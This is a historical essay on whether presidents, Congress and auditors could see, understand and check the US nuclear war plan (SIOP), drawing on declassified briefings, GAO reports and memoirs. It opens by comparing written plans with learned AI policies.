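# Could political leaders read and audit nuclear war plans?

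## What a war plan is and what it takes to audit one

A war plan sets out which forces do what, where and when if a government orders war. Military staffs write them in peacetime because the work takes far longer than a crisis allows. The United States' plan for nuclear war was called the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) from 1961 to 2003. An older kind of war plan is the mobilization plan, a timetable for calling up an army and moving it by rail to its starting positions. Every major power in continental Europe had one ready in 1914.

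Both are very large standard operating procedures, which are written routines for how the members of an organization act in a given situation. Computers can now follow routines that nobody wrote. A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer acquired by training and stores as numbers instead of written instructions, so nobody can read it line by line. To learn what it does, researchers have to test it or use interpretability, a set of methods for finding out what a trained model computes by examining its internal workings.

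People often conclude from this contrast that a written routine can be inspected, unlike a learned one. That may be right, but this depends on whether the politicians responsible for written plans could obtain them, understand them and get them corrected. The US nuclear war plan is a good test case because planners wrote it down in great detail and presidents had good reason to care what was in it.

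In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The Trump administration reaffirmed this policy in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*. In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates and policy experts, meeting at the Vatican's invitation, called for a treaty against "reckless" use of AI in nuclear operations, as the Arms Control Association (2026) reported. Rules like these keep a human in the decision. How much protection that gives depends on whether the person knows what the order will set in motion, which was already a problem when the plan was entirely on paper.

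### The parts of a plan

Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer who helped bring about the SIOP, described it in *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008) as a list in which weapon 22 goes to aim point 1, weapon 23 goes to aim point 2, and so on.

To build the target list, planners start from an intelligence inventory of installations, pick the ones that fit their orders, and group neighboring ones under a common aim point so that one explosion covers several. The first edition, SIOP-62, was numbered for its fiscal year. Drawing on declassified papers, Burr (2004) reports in *The Creation of SIOP-62* that the plan would have sent 3,240 weapons against 1,060 aim points if the whole force took part. Those aim points covered about 2,600 separate installations.

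Then planners match forces to targets. A bomber or missile needs the range, accuracy and explosive power for the job, and it may break down or get shot down on the way. Planners calculate the probability that a target will suffer the required level of damage, which is called its damage expectancy. If one weapon leaves this probability too low, they add another.

Timing is difficult because one nuclear explosion can wreck the next bomber or warhead behind it. Planners therefore stagger launches and slow down or speed up individual aircraft, which requires a common clock. In October 1960 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command at Omaha that ran the bombers and land-based missiles, wanted two starting times, one for the order to execute and one for the operation itself, with a fifteen-minute allowance. The Joint Staff in Washington insisted on a single reference hour, and SAC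 gave way once everyone accepted the fifteen minutes as a planning assumption.

A president chooses an attack option, a prepared package of strikes that he can order as a unit, rather than assigning individual weapons to aim points. He may also apply a withhold, a prepared exclusion of some country or class of targets. The last part of the plan is the execution message, a coded order that names the option and the hour. It can be short because the crews already hold their detailed instructions.

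The mobilization plans of 1914 had most of the same parts as a nuclear war plan. Their forces were army corps, their aim points were railway stations near a frontier, and their execution message was a telegram.

### From the president to the planners

The SIOP came at the bottom of a chain of orders. *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, described the chain. A president signs a directive on what nuclear weapons are for and how the country might use them. Ronald Reagan had signed the directive in force in 1991 in November 1981, and officials told GAO that George H. W. Bush had reaffirmed it. The secretary of defense turns the directive into policy guidance of fourteen pages or slightly more. This contains targeting objectives, types of targets and a few warnings, such as that planners must not assume perfect communications. "Guidance"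 normally means these two sets of short policy orders.

Next, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, issued an annex of about 250 pages. It specified how many attack options the planners had to build, what each should accomplish, under what circumstances it would be used, and how much damage was enough. The joint target planning staff (JSTPS) in Omaha then wrote the plan. An edition took about eighteen months to produce, and a new one came into effect every October.

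A president who had memorized both his own guidance and the secretary's would have read only a small fraction of what the planners worked from, and none of the plan. The planners also had to interpret the guidance. In a 1986 interview, WGBH's *Rivalry Between Military Branches over Nuclear Targeting*, a naval officer who joined the first planning staff in 1960 and later returned as its deputy director recalled that the objective was clear but nobody had defined how to reach it. He said a committee of officers from the services and commands therefore decided what the guidance meant and how reliable to assume each weapon was. Civilians in the Pentagon's policy office told GAO that by 1991 they were discussing possible changes to the guidance with the planning staff beforehand, to find out how the staff would interpret them and how they would affect the SIOP.

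This account of the chain comes from officials. The auditors did not see the policy documents or the details of the plan, so they could not verify that the process worked as described.

They had the same trouble when they came back two decades later for GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012). Officials told them that the process was virtually unchanged, though Strategic Command, which replaced SAC in 1992, now wrote the plan. The later account suggests that one level of guidance can fall years behind another. The secretary of defense had issued new guidance in May 2008, but the chairman's more detailed version still dated from 2004. Joint Staff officials agreed that it should have been updated to follow the secretary's. They had delayed it first for a policy review and then to wait for new orders from the president. The process is slow even when nothing stalls. According to the Federation of American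 Scientists' chronology, a policy review that ended in late 2001 was not reflected in the secretary's guidance until April 2004, or in the chairman's until that December.

The latest presidential guidance dates from March 2024, and in August 2026 the Pentagon was planning to revise it again. By law, the Pentagon must send a report on revised guidance before putting it into effect.

### How the single plan came about

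Before 1960 there was no single plan to audit. During the 1950s nuclear weapons spread through the Air Force, Navy and Army, and the commanders who held them each planned their own attacks, often on the same targets. Officers met at worldwide conferences to compare target lists and keep their forces from arriving over the same place at the same time, but the naval officer in the WGBH interview said that afterwards "nothing was really done about it".

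In November 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower heard a briefing on an imaginary war in which the United States struck every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He thought there was a limit to the devastation people could endure, and asked for a study of which targets would best deter the Soviet Union. The study favored a mix of military and urban-industrial targets and claimed that attacking them would let the United States prevail. That became the premise of the SIOP, according to the National Security Archive's *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked* (2014).

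Meanwhile General Nathan Twining, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had proposed in August 1959 a national target list and one integrated plan, "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible". The services fell out over who should write it. The Air Force wanted SAC. The Navy and Marines wanted the Joint Chiefs. Kent, at that time a colonel on the Air Staff, persuaded his superiors to stop asking for command of the Navy's missile submarines, which they were never going to get, and to ask only for a joint planning staff at Omaha under SAC's commander. Omaha's computers were a selling point. (A Navy inquiry in October 1960 found that they did less than 5 percent of the targeting work.)

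On 11 August 1960 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, met Eisenhower for two hours to argue against the arrangement proposed by Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense. One of his objections was that the Joint Chiefs would find it very difficult to review the target list and the plan if some other body created them. Eisenhower had some sympathy but wanted the first strike completely integrated, and he approved the arrangement. General Thomas Power, the commander of SAC, became director of the new staff as well. The naval officer got a call on a Thursday morning with orders to move permanently to Omaha by Sunday afternoon.

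The staff had a plan ready by December, and Kent is frank about how the Air Force got it approved. The Navy and Army disputed SAC's assumptions about how many bombers would survive on their bases, how many would get past Soviet defenses, and how much it took to destroy a factory. Kent avoided these disputes by defining the plan as only the assignment of weapons to aim points. What the weapons would do when they got there was a separate question, which people could go on debating. Power invited the other services to propose changes to the assignments and accepted every one. He then told Gates that nobody disputed the plan, and Gates told the Joint Chiefs to approve it without change.

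Kent, writing nearly half a century later, dates this to 18 and 19 December. The Joint Chiefs' own papers, in Burr, date the Omaha meeting to 1 December and the approval to about a week later, so his memory for dates is doubtful and his dialogue probably is too. But the Navy and Army kept sending in the same objections for weeks after the approval, which fits his story. The secretary of defense and all the chiefs had gone to Omaha, reviewed the plan and approved it without settling the argument over its assumptions. SIOP-62 took effect on 1 April 1961.

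The historian David Rosenberg, one of the first two researchers to gain access to the Navy's files on the subject, called SIOP-62 both a technical triumph and "an American Schlieffen Plan". Germany's pre-1914 Schlieffen Plan, to attack France first and deal with Russia afterwards, was infamous for its inflexibility, and Rosenberg thought the American plan had even less basis in political and military reality. The naval officer in the WGBH interview disagreed, insisting that the first SIOP had a considerable number of options and that the story of one massive strike was wrong. He was there, and he has a point about the existence of options. But the planning staff itself maintained that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that leaving out any category of targets would make it less effective, which is close to Rosenberg's complaint. His comparison concerns the plans' rigidity,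 not whether a politician could have read either one and found that rigidity in time.

For orientation, these are the main dates:

- 1914: the continental powers put their mobilization plans into operation in late July and early August.
- 1961: SIOP-62 takes effect.
- 1962: SIOP-63 adds options against military targets only and some withholds. An insider later called the result "five choices for massive retaliation".
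- 1974: the Nixon administration issues guidance that asks for limited options.
- 1980: President Jimmy Carter signs new guidance, Presidential Directive 59.
- 1989–91: the secretary of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs conduct a major review of SIOP targeting.
- 2003: Strategic Command drops the name SIOP, and the plan becomes an ordinary numbered operations plan, OPLAN 8044.

The name was last changed because the single large plan was becoming what Strategic Command called "a family of plans" (*U.S. Changes Name of Nuclear War Plan*, 2004). The command's leader had decided on a new name in 1992, but it was not adopted, and the command's records contain no explanation. According to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the current plan, OPLAN 8010-12, covers Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

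### Five tests

In an audit, someone who answers to the political leader examines a plan or system and can find its faults and get them corrected. An audit of a war plan consists of five tests.

1. Access: can the leader, or someone acting for the leader, see the plan itself and not just a talk about it?
2. Understanding: having seen it, can that person tell what would happen if the order went out?
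3. Checking the calculations: can that person rework figures such as damage expectancy, and question the assumptions that went into them?
4. Conformity with orders: can that person compare the plan with the guidance and notice where the planners did something else?
5. Change in a crisis: can the leader alter the plan, or leave part of it out, when war may be days or hours away, and know what this does to the rest?

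Passing one of these does not guarantee passing another. According to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001), very few people in the White House or Congress have ever read the SIOP, and even fewer understand the method behind it. Around 1990, civilian officials checked each finished SIOP against the guidance, but they worked from a summary presentation.

A plan should not fail because the president could not check it in person. Heads of government send someone else to audit the tax office, and the first four tests are fair if a trusted delegate can pass them. The delegate needs the technical training to follow the work, enough authority to make the planners hand over their papers, and a career that does not depend on the planners' goodwill. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, was such a delegate, and he went to Omaha in November 1960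 to inspect the SIOP.

A delegate is less help when a president wants to change the plan during a crisis. Advisers can be in the room or on the phone, but only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and there may be no time to send anyone to Omaha to find out what would happen to the plan if he left China out of it.

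## Getting to see the plan

Strategic Air Command withheld its war plans from its own military superiors before it withheld them from politicians. In the late 1940s and 1950s, war plans were supposed to go to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretary of defense and the president, who could accept or reject them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. But David Rosenberg's "The Origins of Overkill" (1983) found that in the early 1950s General Curtis LeMay, who ran SAC from 1948 to 1957, failed to submit his yearly plans to the Joint Chiefs for review.

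SAC presented its plan in a talk. On 15 March 1954, it briefed about thirty officers from all the services at Omaha from 8:30 a.m. until about 3 p.m., with LeMay taking questions for the last half hour. A naval officer who attended reported in the U.S. Navy's *SAC Briefing 18 MAR 1954* (1954) that he understood it to be the same briefing SAC had given the new Joint Chiefs the previous July. His memo shows that officers outside SAC could learn a good deal about what it intended to do. But LeMay's staff chose what the briefing covered, and nobody could take the plan away and check it.

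SAC answered to the Joint Chiefs for its operations, so the Chiefs could have ordered LeMay to hand over the plan. Civilians also learned something about it. In the same decade, Gerard Smith, a State Department official, wrote a report on how destructive SAC's attack plans were. The National Security Archive (2020) has published the report.

### Extremely Sensitive Information

The planning staff wrote the first SIOP in 1960, and its architects created a new secrecy category for it, Extremely Sensitive Information (ESI). Burr traces the category to a Joint Staff cable of 25 November 1960. A reader now needed separate approval, based on a need to know, in addition to a top secret clearance.

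The U.S. Air Force's *Safeguarding the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP)* (1994) explains how this worked. The Air Force divided the material into categories and kept access lists. Clerks marked the foot of every page that contained any of it, labeled each paragraph, and stored the papers apart from other secrets. Every January the commands reported how many people had access, by category and by whether they were military, civilian or contractors.

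The Air Force's most senior generals and the commanders who would have to carry out the SIOP could grant access to it. They could delegate this power, in the larger headquarters as far down as a division chief with the rank of colonel. Someone who lost access could appeal, but only within the Air Force. These were the Air Force's rules for its own people, so they do not describe how a White House official would have gained access. They do show that the military could give outsiders access when it needed them, because the rules provided for contractors whose work required them to read or even produce SIOP material.

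Most of these people would have seen only part of the plan. A bomber crew needs only its own route and target. The number of people with access is therefore a poor guide to how many could have read the whole plan.

The category remained in use after the SIOP's name was dropped. The U.S. Navy's *Safeguarding Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information* (2023) applies to material that used to carry the SIOP label. The Department of Defense Inspector General audited how the Pentagon handles this material, without reviewing the plan itself, and found that the Joint Staff had adequate procedures for alerting officials if any of it were compromised.

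### Ellsberg's account

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. A decade earlier, he worked on nuclear war planning as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. His memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) describes the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan, a document that ranked above the SIOP. In it, the Joint Chiefs told commanders which wars to prepare for and how.

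Ellsberg writes that Air Force officers let him read the plan, and that the Joint Chiefs had forbidden their staffs to use its title or initials in papers that went to the secretary of defense's office. Civilians there did not ask for the plan because they did not know it existed. If he is right, this was a more effective barrier than any access list, because an official who is refused access can at least complain to the president.

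Documents confirm parts of this. The Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan existed and mattered. GAO reported in an unclassified fact sheet that the SIOP's planners worked in 1991 from a long annex to it. Ellsberg's position is also well documented. He drafted the nation's basic security policy in May 1961, and in *Basic National Security Policy (BNSP)* he posted both his own copy and one that the Joint Chiefs declassified in 1983. The Undark review of his memoir credits him with drafting operational plans for nuclear war, but this document is policy guidance. Burr cites the political scientist Peter Feaver on the trouble even properly cleared civilians had getting access to the SIOP.

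The evidence for the order to hide the title, however, and for how little the civilians knew, is largely Ellsberg's word. He had copied a large set of nuclear documents, which he meant to release after the Vietnam ones, and gave them to his brother Harry. Harry hid them in a compost heap and then in the town dump, where a tropical storm destroyed them, according to the same review as reposted by MR Online.

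Ellsberg's memoir appeared more than fifty years after the events, when he was campaigning against the weapons he had helped plan for. His account is still plausible, because he was in a position to know and it fits LeMay's conduct a few years earlier. But his charge concerns only the document that governed the other plans. The Joint Chiefs cannot have been hiding the existence of every nuclear war plan from every civilian, because Defense Secretary Gates had reviewed the SIOP in 1960.

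### Kissinger in Omaha

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security assistant, came closer than most to being the kind of delegate an audit needs. Nixon listened to him, and he had been pressing the Pentagon for smaller attack options since hearing a SIOP briefing there in January 1969. In March 1970 he flew to SAC headquarters to learn more.

General Bruce Holloway, who commanded SAC and directed the target planning staff, reported on the visit in a cable to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force chief of staff. He said the briefings had been well received and that Kissinger had taken an interest in how flexible the options were. He added that "certain aspects of the SIOP … were deliberately not gone into". Burr (2005) published the cable in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, along with a record of Kissinger's telephone call the same day to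 Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state.

Kissinger was less satisfied than Holloway thought. He seems to have doubted that options that used an "enormous number of missiles" and only a few bombers were really limited. He had also challenged SAC's claim that a certain Soviet anti-aircraft missile could shoot down ballistic missiles, and told Richardson, "I made them back up." He could find weak points in what the planners showed him but could do nothing about what they left out, and neither document suggests he knew they had left anything out.

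The cable does not identify the missing aspects. They may have been operational details that a visitor from the White House had no reason to want. But Holloway reported the omission in writing to two of the country's most senior officers, which suggests he expected them to approve. Kissinger could still be surprised three years later. When someone mentioned categories of targets in China at a meeting on nuclear policy in August 1973, he asked a general, "What are you talking about? Is this on paper?"

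Burr said in 2004 that possibly no civilian official had ever seen the SIOP itself, which, according to one author he cites, amounts to a stack of computer printouts. Nobody outside the system can test his claim, and it may be too strong, since a few Pentagon civilians won much better access in 1989–91. Much depends on what counts as seeing the plan. Someone who has read a summary of the attack options knows roughly how many weapons each would use. To check the planners' work, that person would have to start with the printouts, where the planners would have recorded which weapon goes to which aim point.

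After a hearing in November 2011, Representative Michael Turner asked how many military personnel had full or partial access to the SIOP's successor. General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, replied in general terms that full access to every portion was limited to "our most senior leadership".

### Congress and its auditors

Congress pays for the weapons, and the war plan helps determine how many of them the military says it needs. Senator Bob Kerrey, the ranking member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted to see the plan for that reason. A congressional source told Inside the Air Force (2000) that Kerrey's theory was that anyone who "actually saw the war plan", with 6,000 missiles pointed at Russia, would ask whether the country really needed it.

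In the spring of 2000, senators of both parties invited the Pentagon to explain the SIOP in detail at a classified meeting. In *Strategic Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Kerrey (2000) told the Senate that June that the briefers included Admiral Richard Mies, the head of Strategic Command. Kerrey also said that Congress needed both the president's guidance and the details of the SIOP, but he did not get them. In an October letter to Defense Secretary William Cohen, Kerrey (2000) complained that he had asked for the details for some time and had been told every time that he was "not entitled to know". He had raised the matter in Cohen's office the week before. The Federation of American Scientists' *Guidance on Nuclear Targeting is "Tightly Controlled"* reports that he never received a reply.

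Eleven years later, answering questions from Turner, the senior Pentagon official James Miller said that the department held fewer than twenty copies of the president's guidance. There were fewer than 200 copies each of the secretary of defense's guidance and the chairman's. When asked how many people in the legislative branch had access, Miller gave no figure and said only that instances of access for members and senior staff had been "quite limited and under restrictive terms". A few members or aides have evidently read some of the guidance, though Miller was not talking about the war plan.

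GAO fared no better than Kerrey, even though an act of Congress required its 2012 report. The Pentagon refused to give the auditors the war plan or the guidance issued by the president, the secretary and the chairman. Instead, it gave them information papers and briefings that officials in the secretary's office, the Joint Staff and Strategic Command had prepared in answer to their questions. The auditors then corroborated these by interviewing officials from the same organizations.

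GAO conceded in 1991 that such restrictions limited what it could verify, but in 2012 it stated that its evidence was sufficient and that it had achieved its objectives. The 2012 statement is defensible because GAO's objective was to describe changes in the process. It would not be defensible if the objective had been to find out whether the process worked. Both reports also had classified versions, so limits on what GAO could publish do not fully explain the gap.

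The law now gives Congress more than Kerrey had, but in the same form. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Posture* chapter requires the secretary of defense to brief the defense committees by 15 March each year on the "nuclear weapons employment strategy, plans, and options". It also requires a report, at least sixty days before any change of strategy, describing how the plans and options will change.

Neither provision entitles anyone to see the plan. The last such report, the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), was short and unclassified, and cost about $20,200 to prepare. A committee can ask hard questions at an annual briefing and may learn a lot from the answers, but it still has to take the briefer's word for what is in the plan, as the thirty officers at Omaha did in 1954.

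### How much secrecy the plan needs

The planners have a good reason for secrecy, because an enemy who has the plan can defeat it. In SIOP-62, for example, the first strikes were meant to destroy air defenses and open corridors for later bombers, which would fly through on a fixed timetable. A Soviet commander who had the plan would have known where and when to send his fighters. He could also have moved his own bombers to bases the Americans had not targeted. Official grounds for withholding such material include military plans and the vulnerabilities of systems and plans, according to a letter from the Department of Defense Inspector General.

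A stolen plan remains dangerous after a new edition comes out. SIOP-63 set the basic pattern of American nuclear war plans until the mid-1970s, so a copy stolen in 1963 would have been useful for a decade.

Cleared insiders also leak. Ellsberg had every clearance he needed when he copied his nuclear papers. Burr believes the SIOP first appeared in the press in December 1973, when *The New York Times* reported White House fears that Ellsberg had given it away. The military can fairly say that each additional reader is a risk and that one bad reader could do enormous damage.

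This justifies strict conditions on access, such as having auditors read the plan in a guarded room at Omaha, take no copies and undergo the same vetting as the officers who work there. It is a much weaker reason to turn away the ranking member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose job already involved such secrets, when contractors were eligible for access to SIOP material. Kerrey did overreach when he argued that no member of Congress should be denied the information, since admitting all 535 would be hard to reconcile with any real secrecy. But the Pentagon could have refused that and still admitted the leaders of two or three committees, or a few GAO auditors.

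The risk of sharing the plan also depends on which parts people want to see. Kerrey suspected that the country had more weapons than it needed. To test this, he could have started with the number of targets of each type and the number of weapons assigned to them. These figures are sensitive, but a Soviet or Russian commander could not have used them to work out where to wait for a bomber. Routes and arrival times are the most dangerous details to leak, and an overseer can do without them for most purposes. An auditor who wants to rework the damage calculations would need far more detail, which is an argument for having a few specialists examine the plan where it is kept instead of sending it to Washington.

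Some of the secrecy does nothing to stop an enemy from defeating the plan. If Ellsberg is right that the title of the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan was hidden from the secretary's staff, hiding it did not make the bombers any safer. GAO printed the title in 1991 without apparent harm. Much of what the government withholds from historians would not help an enemy either. When the National Archives released papers on SIOP-62 in the 1990s, reviewers had blacked out references to the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", although it was no secret that the United States had been aiming at the Soviet Union and China. They also removed the required 75 percent assurance that weapons would reach their release points, a figure the government had released before. Burr and his colleagues appealed and got these details back eight years later. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*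 (2007) called the continued withholding of such material a puzzle.

The overclassification of old papers suggests that reviewers withheld details out of habit, without asking what an enemy could do with them, though it did not itself keep any president or senator from seeing the plan then in force. Some of the secrecy may also have been self-interested. The services were competing for money and missions in the 1950s, and a command that did not show its target list to the Joint Chiefs did not have to defend the number of bombers it required.

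### Refusing and not asking

Some leaders never asked to see the plan, so the planners did not have to refuse them. Pentagon officials turned down Kerrey and the GAO outright, and Holloway's staff showed Kissinger only a selection. None of them had the president's authority to order any officer to produce any paper. Presidents and secretaries of defense sometimes used that kind of authority successfully. General Power let Kistiakowsky study the SIOP only because Kistiakowsky brought a letter from Eisenhower.

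In August 1970, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird ordered the Joint Chiefs to prepare a "detailed, comprehensive, and quantitative analysis" of the SIOP, with help from Gardiner Tucker, the Pentagon's civilian head of systems analysis. The Chiefs delivered it in April 1971. It was much more than a briefing, but it was not an independent audit, because the military was describing its own plan.

A few weeks before Laird gave that order, Kissinger raised the subject with Nixon at a defense budget meeting in San Clemente. He called the SIOP the "horror strategy" and asked for a study of how to reform it. According to Burr, Nixon showed little enthusiasm. Nixon complained at the same meeting about the "unbelievable" layers of bureaucracy in the Pentagon, so he was not in awe of the military.

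It is often hard to tell whether a leader was denied information or did not look for it. In 1914 the German chancellor did not know until the last days of peace that his army's plan opened with an attack on Liège, in neutral Belgium. The generals had not told him, though he had been chancellor for five years. Ellsberg's story makes blame even harder to assign, because officials can hardly be faulted for not requesting a document whose existence the Joint Chiefs had concealed from them. Nixon does not have that excuse, because he had sat through a SIOP briefing in his first week in office and could have sent Kissinger to Omaha with a letter like Kistiakowsky's.

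## What presidents were told in briefings

A president who wanted to know what was in the nuclear war plan got a talk with charts. The government has released most of the script for John F. Kennedy's briefing in September 1961 and parts of the one for Nixon's in January 1969. Readers can use these to judge whether a president who listened carefully could have understood what would happen if he ordered the plan carried out.

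### Kennedy and SIOP-62

The Joint Chiefs briefed Kennedy on SIOP-62 on 13 September 1961, when he had been in office for almost eight months and the plan had been in force for five. In July he had attended a similar briefing, at which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the director of the CIA and others presented plans for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, according to a record that The American Prospect (1994) published. The political scientist Scott Sagan published the script of the September briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), in the journal *International Security* in 1987, without the charts, which censors had removed.

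Much of the briefing covered the plan's origins and how the planners had built it. They had started from the Bombing Encyclopedia, a catalog of more than 80,000 potential targets, and cut it to 3,729 installations grouped under 1,060 aim points. A map showed each aim point as a red circle. Kennedy heard that the United States could launch 1,004 aircraft and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons with fifteen minutes' warning, or 2,244 carrying 3,267 weapons with fourteen hours to prepare.

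The speaker admitted some of the plan's weaknesses. He said that it contained no specific figure for how many American bases would survive, although the planners expected the enemy to attack many of them, and that 22 percent of the force could not operate in all weather. But the script does not mention the Navy's and Army's objections to the planners' assumptions, and a listener could not tell which numbers were reliable. The briefing gave 3,729 installations for the plan's 1,060 aim points, while the declassified papers behind Burr's history of SIOP-62 give about 2,600 for the same aim points. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as another way of counting, but Kennedy would have needed the planners' papers to find it.

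The most serious omission was the number of people the attack would kill. The speaker mentioned casualties only when arguing against limiting the attack, saying they would be "many millions in number" even if the United States did not aim at cities. The missing charts could have held better figures, but the passages around them are about bases, weapons and timing. Kennedy got one number from his own staff six days later, when General Maxwell Taylor, his military representative, sent him a summary of a critique of the plan by Carl Kaysen, a White House aide. The summary put American casualties at 16 million or more if the United States carried out SIOP-62. It appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, where censors have removed the two lines after that figure.

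The word "option" could also mislead. SIOP-62 had fourteen options, but they differed in how much time the forces had to prepare, and none let Kennedy choose what to attack. He could order the whole attack either in retaliation or before a Soviet strike, and he could spare the Soviet satellite states, apart from their defenses. The planners had not designed any other choices into the plan. The speaker said it would be possible to order the forces not to attack cities directly, but that carrying out only part of the plan meant accepting "certain grave risks".

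He gave several reasons. Later bombers relied on earlier strikes to clear their way, so leaving out any class of targets would weaken the rest of the attack. Weapons the United States held back might be destroyed before it could use them. The Soviets might not be able to tell an attack on only military targets from a total one, since about 800 of some 1,000 aim points were military, many were close to cities, and fallout would spread. Finally, commanders who survived a surprise attack would need a simple plan, and too many options would confuse them.

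These are serious arguments, and the one about simplicity was probably right for a force that might have fifteen minutes to act. But the speaker presented as a military necessity something that was partly the planners' choice. The bombers depended on one another's strikes because the planners had routed and timed them that way. He also never estimated how much less effective the attack would be if Kennedy spared the cities, so Kennedy could not decide whether sparing them was worth the loss.

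On 19 September, Taylor, at the White House, sent General Lyman Lemnitzer, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, eight questions for General Power, who was due to see Kennedy the next day. In an attached note (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer*), Taylor wrote that "the briefing last Thursday" had not made clear which controls over the attack already existed and which were for the future. (The previous Thursday was the 14th, so the briefing may have taken place a day after the date on its script.) He added that when officers claimed flexibility would reduce military effectiveness, the White House should find out whether the reduction was serious enough to rule the option out.

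The questions were written in Kennedy's voice. One was how soon the planners could give him an attack that left out certain targets, and at what risk. Censors blacked out those targets in one version, but Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, lists them as cities, government centers, China and the satellite states. Other questions were whether he could stop the attack if the enemy surrendered, whether he could call off the other weapons assigned to a target that one had already destroyed, and how vulnerable the country would be if the bombers on alert took off on a false alarm. One question referred to the plan's sixteen "options", in quotation marks. The number does not match the script, but the quotation marks suggest that the writer doubted these were real options.

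Kennedy probably did not write the questions himself. Taylor sent him the list and suggested forwarding it, and several of the questions follow Kaysen's critique, which was finished eight days before the briefing. Kennedy could follow up the briefing so sharply because Kaysen, a member of his staff, had already studied the SIOP in search of an alternative to it for the crisis over Berlin.

There is no sign that he got his answers. The record of the meeting with Power on 20 September is mostly about Soviet missile numbers and spy flights, along with Power's opinion that the United States should strike first if a general nuclear war was inevitable. Burr found that little of it directly addresses the questions. In a written reply to Taylor on 11 October, Lemnitzer called SIOP-62 "far better than anything previously in existence" and promised important elements of flexibility in the next edition.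 It is unknown whether Taylor told the president about this reply.

### The briefing book and the satchel

The next edition, SIOP-63, took effect on 1 August 1962. A Joint Staff team briefed Kennedy on it on 14 September. He may have heard about it earlier, because his naval aide mentioned a SIOP briefing that spring, but the government's historians found no other record of one.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had been briefed in Omaha in June and wanted more information. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that year's records, he asked Power for tables showing the weapons in each option, their explosive power, their damage expectancy, how much of the Soviet force would survive, and how many people would become casualties. McNamara wanted the estimates by 1 October, so unless they were finished early, Kennedy did not have them at his September briefing.

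Eight days after that briefing, Lemnitzer sent Kennedy the materials and suggested that they stay in the Joint Chiefs' war room when he was not using them. He explained that the plan kept changing, and that his staff could keep the book up to date there and deliver it to the White House within minutes. The same week, he sent McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, the scripts of another nuclear briefing. In his covering memo, *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (1962), Lemnitzer told Bundy that a courier would be on call to take them back once he had studied them.

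Lemnitzer had a point, because a president who relied on an outdated book could give an order that no longer meant what he thought. But having to request the book each time would have made it useful mainly as a reminder. An aide like Kaysen could hardly have spent a month analyzing it under that arrangement, and the Joint Chiefs would have known whenever someone at the White House wanted to look at it.

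Kennedy was also the first president to keep an aide nearby at all times with an emergency satchel, later nicknamed the football. On 1 August 1962, his naval aide, Captain Tazewell Shepard, wrote that Lemnitzer had told Kennedy he could not put the SIOP into effect without consulting the Defense Department. Shepard explained that the satchel therefore contained no information on a subject that censors have blacked out.

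But by late 1962, according to the National Security Archive (2018), the satchel's briefing material included the SIOP's five attack options, two for striking first and three for retaliating. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study of presidents' sole authority over nuclear weapons, quotes the historian William Manchester's description of the satchel in November 1963. Manchester wrote that it held pages with gaudy cartoons, from which an aide could quickly tell Kennedy how many million casualties each form of retaliation would cause. He was writing about the assassination, not war planning, so the details need confirmation. If he was right, the satchel contained the casualty figures that were missing from the 1961 script.

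### Nixon's briefing and the flight from Florida

On 27 January 1969, a week into his presidency, Nixon heard a briefing at the Pentagon on SIOP-4, a later revision of SIOP-63. The plan divided its targets into three tasks. Alpha covered Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces outside cities, along with the main command centers. Bravo covered other military forces outside cities. Charlie covered nuclear forces inside cities and 70 percent of urban industry. The five attack options were combinations of these tasks, and a president could also withhold strikes on the leadership in Moscow or Beijing, or on entire countries.

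Even the smallest option used well over a thousand weapons. Burr writes that the options in 1971 ranged from about 3,200 weapons to about 4,200. Kos and Gibbons write that the most limited option Nixon heard about in 1969 used 1,750. The growth of multiple-warhead missiles may explain some of the difference, or the figures may measure different things.

The slides, which the journalist Hoffman describes in *Four Minutes to Armageddon*, showed Nixon the tasks, the kinds of forces and dozens of possible variations, with a tabbed black book called the decision handbook open in front of him. The briefer assured him that the plan was flexible and the procedures for carrying it out were straightforward. Choosing an alternative would be the hard part. In a slow crisis, the president's advisers might rule out some alternatives early, such as attacking particular countries. In a sudden crisis, he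 might have to consider them all in "no more than a very few minutes".

Nixon's briefing was franker than Kennedy's in 1961 about the position the plan would put a president in. Kennedy was told that too many options would cause confusion, while Nixon was told that he already had a great many and might have almost no time to consider them. Kissinger later said of Nixon that the briefing "didn't fill him with enthusiasm".

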